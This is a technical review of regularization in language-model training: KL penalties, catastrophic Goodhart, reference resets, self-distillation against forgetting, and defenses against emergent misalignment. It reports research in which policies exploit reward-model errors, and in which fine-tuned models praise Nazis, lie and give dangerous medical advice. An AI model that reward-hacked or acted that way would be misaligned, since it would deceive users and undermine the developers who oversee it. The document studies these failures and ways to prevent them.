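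The guarantee has drawbacks. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic model. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend that where a mistake could be catastrophic. The agent must also sometimes stop and ask a human for help. The probability of asking falls over time, in the sense that the sum of its cubes is finite, but this still allows many requests. For example, a rate of one over the square root of the number of steps would satisfy the condition and produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Staying close to human behavior may also limit how far an agent can surpass people. The method rules out only what the demonstrators never do, so the agent can still copy their ordinary faults.

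### Rare responses with enormous rewards

A KL penalty can also fail when the reference is the policy the developer trusts. Kwa and colleagues write the reward as a response's true value plus an error, and ask how often the reference's responses have very large errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows.

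Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, which is heavy-tailed. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one response in a billion. A policy that raises their frequency to 1% has a KL of about 0.15, and its average reward goes up by about 15. If the policy instead raises the frequency of errors above 100,000 from one in a quadrillion to one in 10,000, its average reward again goes up by about 15, but its KL is only 0.0024. With ever larger and rarer errors, the KL can get arbitrarily close to zero while the gain stays the same. If true value has no heavy tail of its own, the policy's average true value then ends up no better than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

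The trick fails when the error is light-tailed. If the chance of the error exceeding x is e^(−x), either shift requires a KL of about 10 for a gain of about 10.

The formula for the optimal policy fails in the heavy-tailed case. Its normalizing constant Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, which is infinite for every β, so no optimum exists. Training need not end in catastrophe, however, because the low-KL policies are one of many families with high scores, and which family a run approaches depends on the details of training.

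Kwa and colleagues also prove that lowering β raises the average true value without limit if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. The independence condition is important. If the reward model makes errors only on responses of middling quality, for example, the middling responses it overrates get the highest scores, and strong selection for reward picks them over the best responses.

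Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their rewards looked light-tailed. Rewards for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model scored as highly as possible. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL of 13.35, a very small gain for that much divergence. But Gao and colleagues had found that quality fell with more optimization, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value are not independent in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked.

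A reward with an upper limit, such as a simple check for right or wrong answers, cannot have a heavy upper tail. But limits do not prevent hacking in general. The silent teacher case involved hacking even though the reward never exceeded 1. Limits can also distort the goal. If a trading agent's reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, the agent has no incentive to seek larger profits or avoid larger losses.

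### A stricter penalty

KL grows with the logarithm of how much likelier a response has become, which is why rare responses are so cheap. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, penalize the ratio itself, using the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(P‖Q) = ½ × Σ Q(y) × (P(y)/Q(y) − 1)².

For the earlier rise from one in a billion to 1%, chi-squared is about 50,000, against 0.15 for KL.

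Chi-squared also measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Let C be the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the new policy's responses, which equals 1 + 2χ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on the new policy's responses is at most √C times its root-mean-square error on the reference's responses. So a reward model that is accurate on the reference's responses is still fairly accurate for any policy with a small C.

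χPO changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses ln(π/π_ref), χPO uses π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref), and it clips extreme values. χPO keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation that lets DPO work without a reward model. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as before. Under χPO's mix of KL and chi-squared penalties, the limit is about 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

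Huang and colleagues prove that, given n comparisons, χPO falls short of any other policy by an amount that grows with √(C/n), where C belongs to that other policy. A good policy that the data cover well is thus enough for a good result. DPO's known guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The proof for χPO assumes that:

- the compared responses come from the reference;
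- people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model;
- the model can represent the regularized optimum, with bounded implicit rewards;
- the developer sets β to suit the policy used for comparison, since a default β gives a weaker bound.

The bound also worsens exponentially as the range of rewards grows. Huang and colleagues show that no method can have a guarantee of this form for more general kinds of preference.

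A stricter penalty makes the starting point matter more. If the penalty is strict enough to keep a one-in-a-billion hack from becoming common, it also holds back a good answer that started out equally rare.

### Moving the reference during training

A developer who wants large changes while keeping an anchor can update the reference during training. In a *reference reset*, the current policy becomes the new reference.

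In theory, resetting the reference has the same effect as weakening the penalty. The first stage of training, with strength β, has the optimum π₁ ∝ π_ref × exp(r/β), where ∝ means "proportional to". The second stage uses π₁ as its reference, so its optimum is π₂ ∝ π₁ × exp(r/β) ∝ π_ref × exp(2r/β). After k stages (k − 1 resets), the exponent is kr/β, the same as in a single run with strength β/k. In the earlier example of honest and flattering answers, four stages at β = 1 would raise honesty from 20% to 93%, as one run at β = 0.25 did.

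Ackermann and colleagues found that resets reduced reward hacking, although the explanation above would, on its own, predict an increase. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using one reward model for training and a stronger "gold" one to stand in for true quality. With a reset every 200 steps, the share of summaries that the gold model scored above a reference summary rose from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, from 68.5% to 76.4% for a 2.8-billion one, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for the smallest Qwen model. For a larger Qwen model, it fell from 82.5% to 82.0%. With the smaller Pythia model, no fixed β matched the resets, and lowering β in step with the stages helped less than resets did. Where theory predicted equal optima, training-reward scores were similar, but gold scores were much higher with resets.

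The proposed explanation is that resets help keep the policy in flat regions of the reward, where small changes in the weights affect the reward less. After each reset, the gradient is large and the reward climbs quickly. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a flat region, where the training reward model agreed better with the gold one. The next stage starts there, and its penalty keeps the policy nearby, while a weak penalty toward the original model does not. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which language does not have, and the reward model can still be wrong in a flat region.

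A second reason may be that Ackermann and colleagues added the KL term to the loss instead of the reward. Shah and colleagues showed that this does not optimize the intended objective, so the runs may not have been approaching the optima in the formula, with or without resets. The benefit of resets also depends on the task. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets beat a fixed reference at only one of three model sizes, 17.4% to 16.9%, and did worse at the largest, 49.2% to 52.8%.

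*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combines two KL penalties, one toward the original model with weight α and one toward the current policy with weight 1 − α. Together they are equivalent to a single penalty toward a rescaled blend of the two, π₀^α × π_t^(1−α). On requests for help, judged by another language model, the version of this method with standard update clipping beat the original model 90.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for standard RL. It won 60.4% of direct comparisons with standard RL. If each round reached its optimum, repeated rounds would converge on the optimum of a single run penalized only toward the original model, at strength αβ, where β is the overall penalty strength. The original model would therefore continue to constrain the policy, whereas resetting the reference indefinitely would eventually leave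 the policy determined by the reward alone.

### Updated references in DPO

In DPO, updates shrink as the model moves away from its reference. Replacing the reference with the current model restores them to full size. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to update the reference. One blends some of the current weights into it at every step, and the other replaces it at fixed intervals. The table gives win rates, judged by GPT-4, for 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on two benchmarks of general requests.

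| Starting model and benchmark | Fixed reference | Blended | Replaced every 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Base, Arena-Hard | 15.9% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Instruct, Arena-Hard | 32.6% | 34.7% | 32.4% |

The gains were large for the base model and small for the instruction-trained model. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference scores from an earlier paper and copied its set-up, so small differences mean little. In separate tests on Pythia models, training with updated references also produced higher-rated answers than training with a fixed one when the trained models had the same high KL divergence from the original model.

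The update schedule can also make results worse. When a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarize with a blending weight of 0.8, it lost 75% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. A weight of 0.6 gave a modest win, although 0.8 worked for Llama 3. Ackermann and colleagues tried updated references in DPO on their own summarization task and found almost no benefit, with the four models' scores changing by between −1.4 and +1.8 points. They speculate that resets help mainly by avoiding sharp peaks in a reward model, which DPO doesn't use.

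### Which model should be the reference?

Even with a perfect reward, an anchored run can fail because a poor reference keeps the model from good answers. Developers often make small assistants by distilling a large model into a small one, which means training the small model on the large one's outputs, and then training the small model on preferences. Cha and Cho (2025) study this method in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*. Distillation tends to drop rare behaviors. If a desirable answer is among them, the small model seldom produces it during preference training, and the KL penalty discourages it when it does appear. Cha and Cho recommend training the large model on preferences before distilling it.

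They tested both orders on a toy problem with eight clusters of points, one of which was the target. The larger model could represent six clusters and the small one three or four. Over 20 random seeds, aligning first gave higher rewards and steadier results with both RL and DPO, and more training did not make up for using the other order. They repeated the comparison with SmolLM2 language models of 360 and 135 million parameters. Aligning the larger one first again produced a better small model, measured by an artificial reward that favored text likely under a chosen target model. But the larger model differed in capacity as well as in the range of its answers, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the reference.

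Their claim that DPO updates nearly vanish when the reference gives the preferred answer a tiny probability also needs qualifying. When training starts from the reference, the first updates are full size, and how much later ones shrink depends on β. If the reference makes the wrong answer 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, then by the time the model gives both answers equal probability, updates have shrunk to 0.2% of their initial size at β = 1, but only to 67% at β = 0.1.

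### Training without a reference

The rise of *verifiable rewards*, such as automatic checks of math answers or code, has weakened the case for a KL term. These checks are harder to fool than a learned reward model, and reasoning models may need to move far from where they started. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the 2025 technical reports for GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 describe training without the KL penalty, while the Kimi K2 report describes keeping it for stability. The Kimi K2 claim seems to conflict with Lambert's statement that the Kimi recipes use no reference policy, but both could be right if Kimi's penalty is measured against the recent version of the model that generated the training samples. He and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that whether to use a reference depends on the task, and that developers can sometimes leave it out.

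A rule-based reward can favor the wrong behavior even when the model cannot cheat the rule. On GSM8K, the reward combined correctness with points for formatting, and without regularization the smaller model focused on formatting at the expense of accuracy. On MATH, a harder problem set, Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no penalty and grouped the questions by how well the original model had done on them. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. With gradient regularization and still no reference, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2%.

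## How does self-distillation protect old abilities?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model trains on its own responses, which helps keep it close to where it started even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lacks this protection because it uses text that someone else wrote. Self-distillation brings the model's own outputs back into training.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a neural network on a new task can make it worse at tasks it could already do, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. This happens because old and new tasks share weights, and the new task's loss function has no term that protects performance on the old ones. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports a typical case. Fine-tuning Meta's chat model Llama-2-7b-chat on function calls, which are structured requests that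 a program can execute, raised its accuracy on them from 19.6% to 34.8%. But its accuracy fell from 29.4% to 21.5% on grade-school math and from 13.4% to 9.8% on a coding test.

Developers can protect a model's old abilities by continuing to train it on data from the old tasks alongside the new. When they don't have the old data, as is often the case, they can ask the model to write substitutes, or they can build its old behavior into the training on the new task.

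### Matching the old model's probabilities

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, took the second route with image classifiers. One of their examples is a construction-site system that recognizes safety vests and hard hats and now has to detect improper footwear. If the original training images are gone, their method works as follows:

1. Run the original network on every new footwear image and record the probabilities it gives to the old labels, such as "hard hat".
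2. Add outputs for the new labels, and train only the weights of those outputs until they settle.
3. Train all the weights together on the sum of two losses. One is low when the new labels are correct, and the other is low when the old labels' probabilities match the recorded ones.

Before comparing probabilities, the method takes the square root of each and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives small probabilities more influence. For example, 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. This detail mattered little, since other reasonable measures of similarity worked almost as well.

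Pictures of boots are a poor sample of what a hard-hat detector has to handle, which is the method's weak point. Li and Hoiem acknowledge this, but found that the method preserved old abilities well anyway. The paper on A-LTM, a nearly identical method, concluded that old data was necessary. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks. They started from networks trained on large datasets and added small tasks, while the A-LTM experiments started with small datasets and added large ones. Fine-tuning a language model usually resembles Li and Hoiem's setup.

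### Rewriting the training answers

Two later methods for language models share the name Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, or SDFT. The version by Yang and colleagues changes only the training data. The model receives each question with the dataset's answer and an instruction to write its own response using that answer as a guide. For math problems, a program checks whether both responses reach the same final answer and keeps the dataset's text if they don't. Ordinary SFT then trains the model on the resulting answers.

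After fine-tuning on rewritten function-call data, the Llama model scored 36.6% on function calls, slightly higher than with the original data. Its math score stayed almost unchanged at 29.1%, and its coding score rose to 15.2%. Rewriting gave weaker protection in other cases, such as fine-tuning on code, where function-call accuracy fell from 19.6% to 8.0% with rewritten answers and to 3.6% with the original ones.

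The largest benefit was in general helpfulness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time before fine-tuning. Its win rate was 23% after fine-tuning on grade-school math with the original answers, and 67% with rewritten ones. Scores on general-knowledge tests barely moved with either kind of data, so ordinary fine-tuning probably damaged how the model answered more than what it knew. When Yang and colleagues mixed the two kinds of answer, forgetting declined as the share of rewritten answers rose.

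Rewriting an answer can also change its meaning. *RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares numerical summaries of what the original and rewritten answers mean, and uses the original when the summaries differ too much.

### A teacher that has seen the answer

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced the other SDFT, which changes the training procedure. The same model acts as student and teacher:

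1. The student receives a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher receives the question plus an expert's answer, presented as an example, and an instruction to respond in its own way. It writes nothing. It only computes next-token probabilities at each point in the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

The finished model receives only the question. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the reference changes during training. The derivation uses reverse KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues found forward KL worked best in practice.

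The method needs a teacher that is good at the task and still close to the original model. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems alone and 100% as the teacher, when it was given a demonstration. The demonstration contained the answer, so the score alone is weak evidence, but the reasoning was also valid in all 50 responses the researchers read. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT on the same demonstrations.

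The table shows results for the same model after training on chemistry questions. "SFT plus repair" adds a second stage, in which the model learns from its original version on general prompts.

| Training | Chemistry | Average of six older tests | Instruction following (one of the six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 65.5% | 74.3% |
| SFT | 66.2% | 53.4% | 35.3% |
| SFT plus repair | 66.0% | 60.2% | 52.9% |
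| SDFT | 70.2% | 64.5% | 66.8% |

SDFT learned the most and lost only one point on average, although it lost 7.5 points in instruction following. It took about four times as long as SFT because the student has to write an answer at every step.

SDFT can also preserve habits that the demonstrations lack. The reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think normally works through a problem at length. SFT on medical answers with no reasoning shortened its responses from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, its responses averaged 4,180 tokens and its accuracy rose to 43.7%.

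### Do unlikely targets cause forgetting?

Both versions of SDFT assume that forgetting comes from training a model on text to which it assigns low probability. *MIXSD* (2026) applies this hypothesis to individual tokens, proposing that a model can learn likely tokens with little change to its weights, but that learning unlikely tokens forces changes that disrupt other behavior. Learning without Forgetting leaves the training text unchanged and limits the resulting shift in the model.

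Suppose someone asks when a new bridge opened. The dataset's answer is "Opened 2025", but the model would normally begin "The bridge opened in". If each word is one token, and the model gives "Opened" a probability of 0.002 as the first word and "The" a probability of 0.9, then the SFT loss, −ln p, is 6.2 for "Opened" and 0.1 for "The". The update to a token's score, the number from which the model computes its probability, is proportional to 1 − p, so the update for "Opened" is about ten times as large. Both answers must also include "2025", which adds 4.6 to the loss either way if the model gives it a probability of 0.01. Rewriting the answer in the model's own phrasing therefore removes the loss due to unfamiliar wording but keeps the loss due to the new fact.

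*RL's Razor*, which found that KL measured on the new task predicts forgetting, supports the hypothesis with a toy problem. A small network had to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind. Suppose the original network, given a picture of a 4, assigns a probability of 0.45 to "4", 0.149 to "8", 0.001 to "0", and 0.4 to the odd digits in total. A network that always answered "0" would be perfectly accurate, but its reverse KL from the original would be 6.9. A network that dropped the odd digits and rescaled the rest would be just as accurate, with a reverse KL of 0.51.

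Shenfeld and colleagues had first trained the network to recognize clothing as well, and they measured how much of this ability it lost. KL predicted the loss far better than changes in the network's weights or internal activations did. The size of the weight changes explained between 34% and 58% of the variation, depending on the measure, and changes in activations explained 52% to 55%. They then ran SFT on labels chosen to give the smallest possible KL, and the network forgot less than it did with RL. When they ran SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network, forgetting was about the same as with RL. This is good evidence that RL's advantage comes from the answers the network ends up giving and not from the algorithm itself. However, Shenfeld and colleagues have no explanation for why a shift on the new task damages old ones.

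Self-written text does not always protect old abilities, as the experiments in *MIXSD* show. The method builds each training answer from two versions of the original model, one with the new fact in its prompt and one without it, choosing between them at random for every token. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the average on five general tests was 82.6% before training and 43.2% after SFT. It was 76.4% when every token came from the version with the fact, and 79.9% when 70% of tokens came from the version without it, though the model trained on that mix learned only 85% of the new facts. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the average fell from 56.5% to 14.3% after SFT, and to 8.6% when every token came from the version with the fact. Text that is likely when the fact is in the prompt may still be unlikely without it, which could explain the drop to 8.6%.

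### When new facts damage old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, measured forgetting one fact at a time. They define a *hallucination* as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B short factual questions, such as which country a place is in, and repeated each question 20 times with different examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model always got it right and unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on a separate set of known facts.

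During ordinary SFT, the model first learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%, so learning new facts caused the drop.

To prevent it, Kaplan and colleagues adapted Learning without Forgetting. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch (one pass through the data), froze a copy as the teacher, and continued training on the full set with a forward KL penalty for diverging from that copy. The table compares the result with other approaches.

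| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay (pulls weights toward zero) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from saved weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, weighted by each weight's importance | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA (low-rank weight changes) | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Training only the attention layers | 93.1% | 1.0% |

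Self-distillation kept nearly 13 points more than SFT and learned only about one point less. Training just the attention layers, which move information between tokens, kept even more but learned almost nothing new, so it suits cases where new facts are unwanted. Self-distillation also kept more than SFT after fine-tuning on 15,000 general instructions. Accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5% with SFT but rose to 85.2% with self-distillation.

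Using the original model as the teacher slowed learning and gave the lowest held-out accuracy of any snapshot tried, perhaps because it had not yet learned the question format. The benefit of self-distillation also depended on how well the model knew a fact. For facts that it got right only under some prompts, accuracy fell from about 64% to 43% with SFT and to 58% with self-distillation. For facts whose correct answer was never its top answer, the two methods ended with about the same accuracy, at 14% and 13%.

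These experiments also suggest that low probability is only part of the cause of forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. The model could not have known the country in either case. Yet after a million new facts, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the identifiers. In a smaller test with 10,000 facts and four levels of realism, accuracy dropped by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. The drop was larger when the model's internal representations of the invented names were more like those of real cities.

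The explanation treats the model's knowledge as a single store that links each subject to an answer. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the model's representations of the two names. A KL penalty acts directly on the answers, whereas a penalty on weight changes also applies to changes that don't alter any answers. The theory predicts which facts are most at risk but not how many the model will lose.

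### When the self-teacher fails

SDFT with demonstrations depends on how well the model can use an example in its prompt. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter model learned less with SDFT than with SFT. SDFT beat SFT by four points at 7 billion parameters and by seven at 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues also noticed that students sometimes copied phrases that made sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text...". Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

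*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports worse failures. After SDFT on a tool-use task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on that task fell from 52.6% to 35.1%, while SFT raised it to 66.0%. The SDFT model's average on five older tests did not change, so a check for forgetting alone would not have revealed the failure. With Qwen3-8B-Base, SDFT learned the task slightly better than SFT but cut instruction following from 40.8% to 17.1%, while SFT cut it to 33.1%. One likely cause is that the teacher has to score whatever the student writes, and its probabilities may be a poor guide once the student's answer has gone wrong. The paper's own method avoids this by having the teacher and student predict each token of the expert's answer. Because the paper was promoting a rival method, it may not have used the best settings for SDFT.

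Studies disagree about how well self-distillation teaches entirely new material. Shenfeld and colleagues used it to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about natural disasters that happened after the model's original training. The model then answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after SFT. However, *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* concludes that SDFT learns poorly in unfamiliar domains. The teacher's prompt may explain some of the difference. For the disaster questions, it contained both an article and a worked answer, and accuracy dropped to 75% when it contained only the article.

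Reasoning can suffer as well. *MIXSD* tested a similar method on invented facts, and Qwen3-8B's score on AIME, a hard math competition, fell from 26.0% to 9.4%, below the 12.3% it scored after SFT. Its average over five tests was still higher, at 61.8% compared with 46.1% after SFT. A teacher that can see the answer has less to work out, so its probabilities may favor skipping steps that the student needs.

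A teacher that moves with the student also does little to limit total drift. *iSDFT* (Khamis, Ji and colleagues, 2026) therefore moves the student only part of the way toward the teacher at each token and adds a KL penalty for diverging from the frozen original model. On SDFT's usual tests of older abilities, 73% of iSDFT's scores stayed within half a point of the original model's, compared with 52% for the best alternative. A large improvement would count as a failure on that measure, but iSDFT also produced the largest average gains on ten additional math and coding tests.

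### Replacing a wrong answer

A distillation loss preserves the old model's mistakes as readily as its knowledge, which also makes it harder to remove a planted objective with self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues tested only held-out facts that the model knew, so the 90.8% figure doesn't measure how many of its errors survived.

Where the training data supplies a correction, the two losses pull against each other. Consider a one-word answer, with an SFT loss on the correct word and λ times a forward KL penalty toward the old model. The probabilities that minimize the total are

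q(y) = (t(y) + λ × p(y)) / (1 + λ),

where p is the old model's probability and t is 1 for the correct word and 0 for every other. Suppose the old model gave a wrong answer 80% of the time and the right one 5%. At λ = 1, the new model gives the right answer 52.5% of the time and the old mistake 40%. A test that looks only at the likeliest answer would count the mistake as fixed. Above λ = 1.33, the mistake remains the likeliest answer. A real run may not settle exactly at this compromise, but Kaplan and colleagues did find that a stronger penalty delayed the learning of new facts.

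Giving the teacher the correct answer removes much of this conflict. Li and colleagues do this because a teacher without the answer can limit what the student learns. It works only if the teacher follows the demonstration rather than repeating its earlier answer. Rewriting has a similar weakness, since the new text can repeat the old mistake. A program can catch that in a math problem, but a comparison of overall meaning might miss one wrong date. Larger changes are harder still. Shenfeld and colleagues had difficulty using SDFT to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step.

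Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, show in theory how protection and error can occur together. They represent reasoning as a path through clusters of similar statements, with easy steps inside a cluster and hard steps between clusters. The teacher gets a hint that lists only the hard steps on a correct path. They prove that self-distillation with this hint changes only the weights for steps leaving the statements named in it. SFT changes the weights at every statement on the path, so it can overwrite easy steps that earlier tasks still need. Each step in this model has its own weights, so the model leaves out the interference between similar facts that Kaplan and colleagues found.

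The same restraint also preserves old errors. If the original model sometimes leaves a cluster at the wrong point, the hint does not correct this, and the guaranteed success rate stays below 100% however long training continues. The shortfall is at most proportional to K × M × ε, where K is the number of clusters, M the largest number of correct exit points in any cluster, and ε the chance of reaching a wrong exit. Training can also fail to teach steps that the original model rarely explores. Uemura and Suzuki suggest adding hints that steer the model away from wrong steps, but writing those hints requires knowing which steps are wrong.

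## Does anchoring to an aligned model keep it aligned during further training?

Self-distillation keeps an old model's mistakes along with its abilities, but that matters less if the old model behaves well. Suppose a company lets customers fine-tune its chat assistant through an API, an interface that runs the training without giving them the weights. The assistant is *aligned*, in the loose sense that it is honest, refuses dangerous requests and doesn't try to harm anyone. The company wants it to stay that way whatever data customers train it on. The original assistant is a good reference here, so the main questions are whether anchoring to it keeps the fine-tuned model aligned and what drawbacks anchoring has.

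### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on bad data in one subject can damage its behavior in unrelated ones. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 medical questions with subtly harmful answers. They then asked it eight open-ended questions on other subjects, each in three formats. A second language model scored every response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and a response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned responses rose from 0.08% before training to 19.75% after it. The share was zero when the training data contained good medical answers, so medical fine-tuning alone did not cause the increase.

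Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by training models to write insecure code without warning the user. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, the models went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. In a control experiment, the user asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, and models trained on that version behaved normally on the standard questions. Betley and colleagues' explanation was that putting security holes in code implies malice only when the user hasn't asked for them.

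One of several other explanations is that the model forgets its alignment training, in which case anchoring it to the aligned model is a natural remedy. As evidence, Kaczér and colleagues cite the fact that even harmless fine-tuning can cause some misalignment, though much less than harmful fine-tuning does. In their own tests, training on secure code raised the misaligned share to 1.34%, compared with 4.01% for insecure code.

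Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It also found that models usually mastered the new task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. The training data also makes a big difference. Kaczér and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on insecure code, but 26% after training on bad security advice. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of response length. With lengths equalized, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

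### Five defenses

Kaczér and colleagues compared five defenses that a company could apply during a customer's training run:

- A KL penalty adds to the loss 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the customer's own training examples.
- LDIFS penalizes changes in the model's internal activations on the same examples.
- Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training and removes it afterward. Because the direction is already present, the weights have less need to move that way.
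- Inoculation prompting has a similar purpose but uses words. During training, the system prompt tells the model that it is an evil, malicious assistant.
- Interleaving mixes examples of good behavior into the customer's data, here an extra 5%.

They judged each defense by whether it prevented broad misalignment, let the model learn the narrow bad behavior, let it learn harmless tasks, and kept its answers coherent. The second criterion matters because some customers have good reasons to train unusual behavior. A security firm might want a model that writes vulnerable code for its exercises, and a defense that blocked this training without telling the firm would make the service less useful.

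The table gives averages over four datasets: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. The first two columns of figures are for the general questions, and the last is for new questions from the training data's domain. Interleaving appears in three versions, which differ in where the good examples come from.

| Defense (7B model) | Misaligned, general | Incoherent, general | Misaligned, trained domain |
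|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| Interleaving, self-written examples | 2.4% | 12.9% | 37.2% |

Each figure is based on one training run per dataset, so small differences mean little. The KL penalty removed over 90% of the broad misalignment and gave the most coherent answers, but also removed nearly half of the narrow behavior. LDIFS anchors to the same aligned model, but it had no effect at any strength over a hundredfold range. Inoculation prompting worked much better on a 32-billion-parameter model, where it cut the average from 30.3% to 4.5%.

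Adjusting the strength of the KL penalty did not remove the conflict. With the medical data, a weaker penalty of 0.03 left the narrow behavior intact, but 10.25% of answers to general questions were misaligned. A stronger penalty of 0.3 reduced that figure to zero but also cut bad medical answers from 51.7% to 6.6%.

### A harmless task that the penalty blocked

Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic exercise with redefined symbols to test whether the defenses would interfere with harmless tasks. In one version, "+" means multiply and "×" means add, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10.

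With ordinary symbols, the model got 48% of problems right when trained with the KL penalty and 37% with plain fine-tuning. With "+" and "×" swapped, it got 0% with the penalty and 30% with plain fine-tuning. On two versions that changed more symbols, it got 1% and 0% with the penalty and 34% and 38% with plain fine-tuning. None of the other defenses tested on this task prevented the model from learning it.

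The conflict arises because the penalty applies to the training examples themselves. Wherever the new rule requires an unfamiliar number, the fine-tuning loss pushes the model toward that number and the penalty pushes it back. Even so, a fully trained model should get some answers right. If the original model gives the right token a probability of one in a million, then at a penalty strength of 0.1 the total loss is lowest when the new model gives it a probability of about 0.69 with reverse KL, or 0.91 with forward KL. The model scored zero probably because the penalty also slowed learning so much that one pass through the data wasn't enough.

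The KL penalty interfered less with learning on more realistic tasks. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model to answer questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. It scored zero at first, 41.6% after plain fine-tuning and 44.6% with the KL penalty. The answers are excerpts from the passage, so the model may have needed to learn a new skill without abandoning an old habit. In reinforcement learning on grade-school math, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 1.0, it ended at 61.3%, below where it started. Preventive steering, which had worked so well against misalignment, did worse here, with accuracy falling to 38.3% at the strength used in the table.

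### Choosing the good examples

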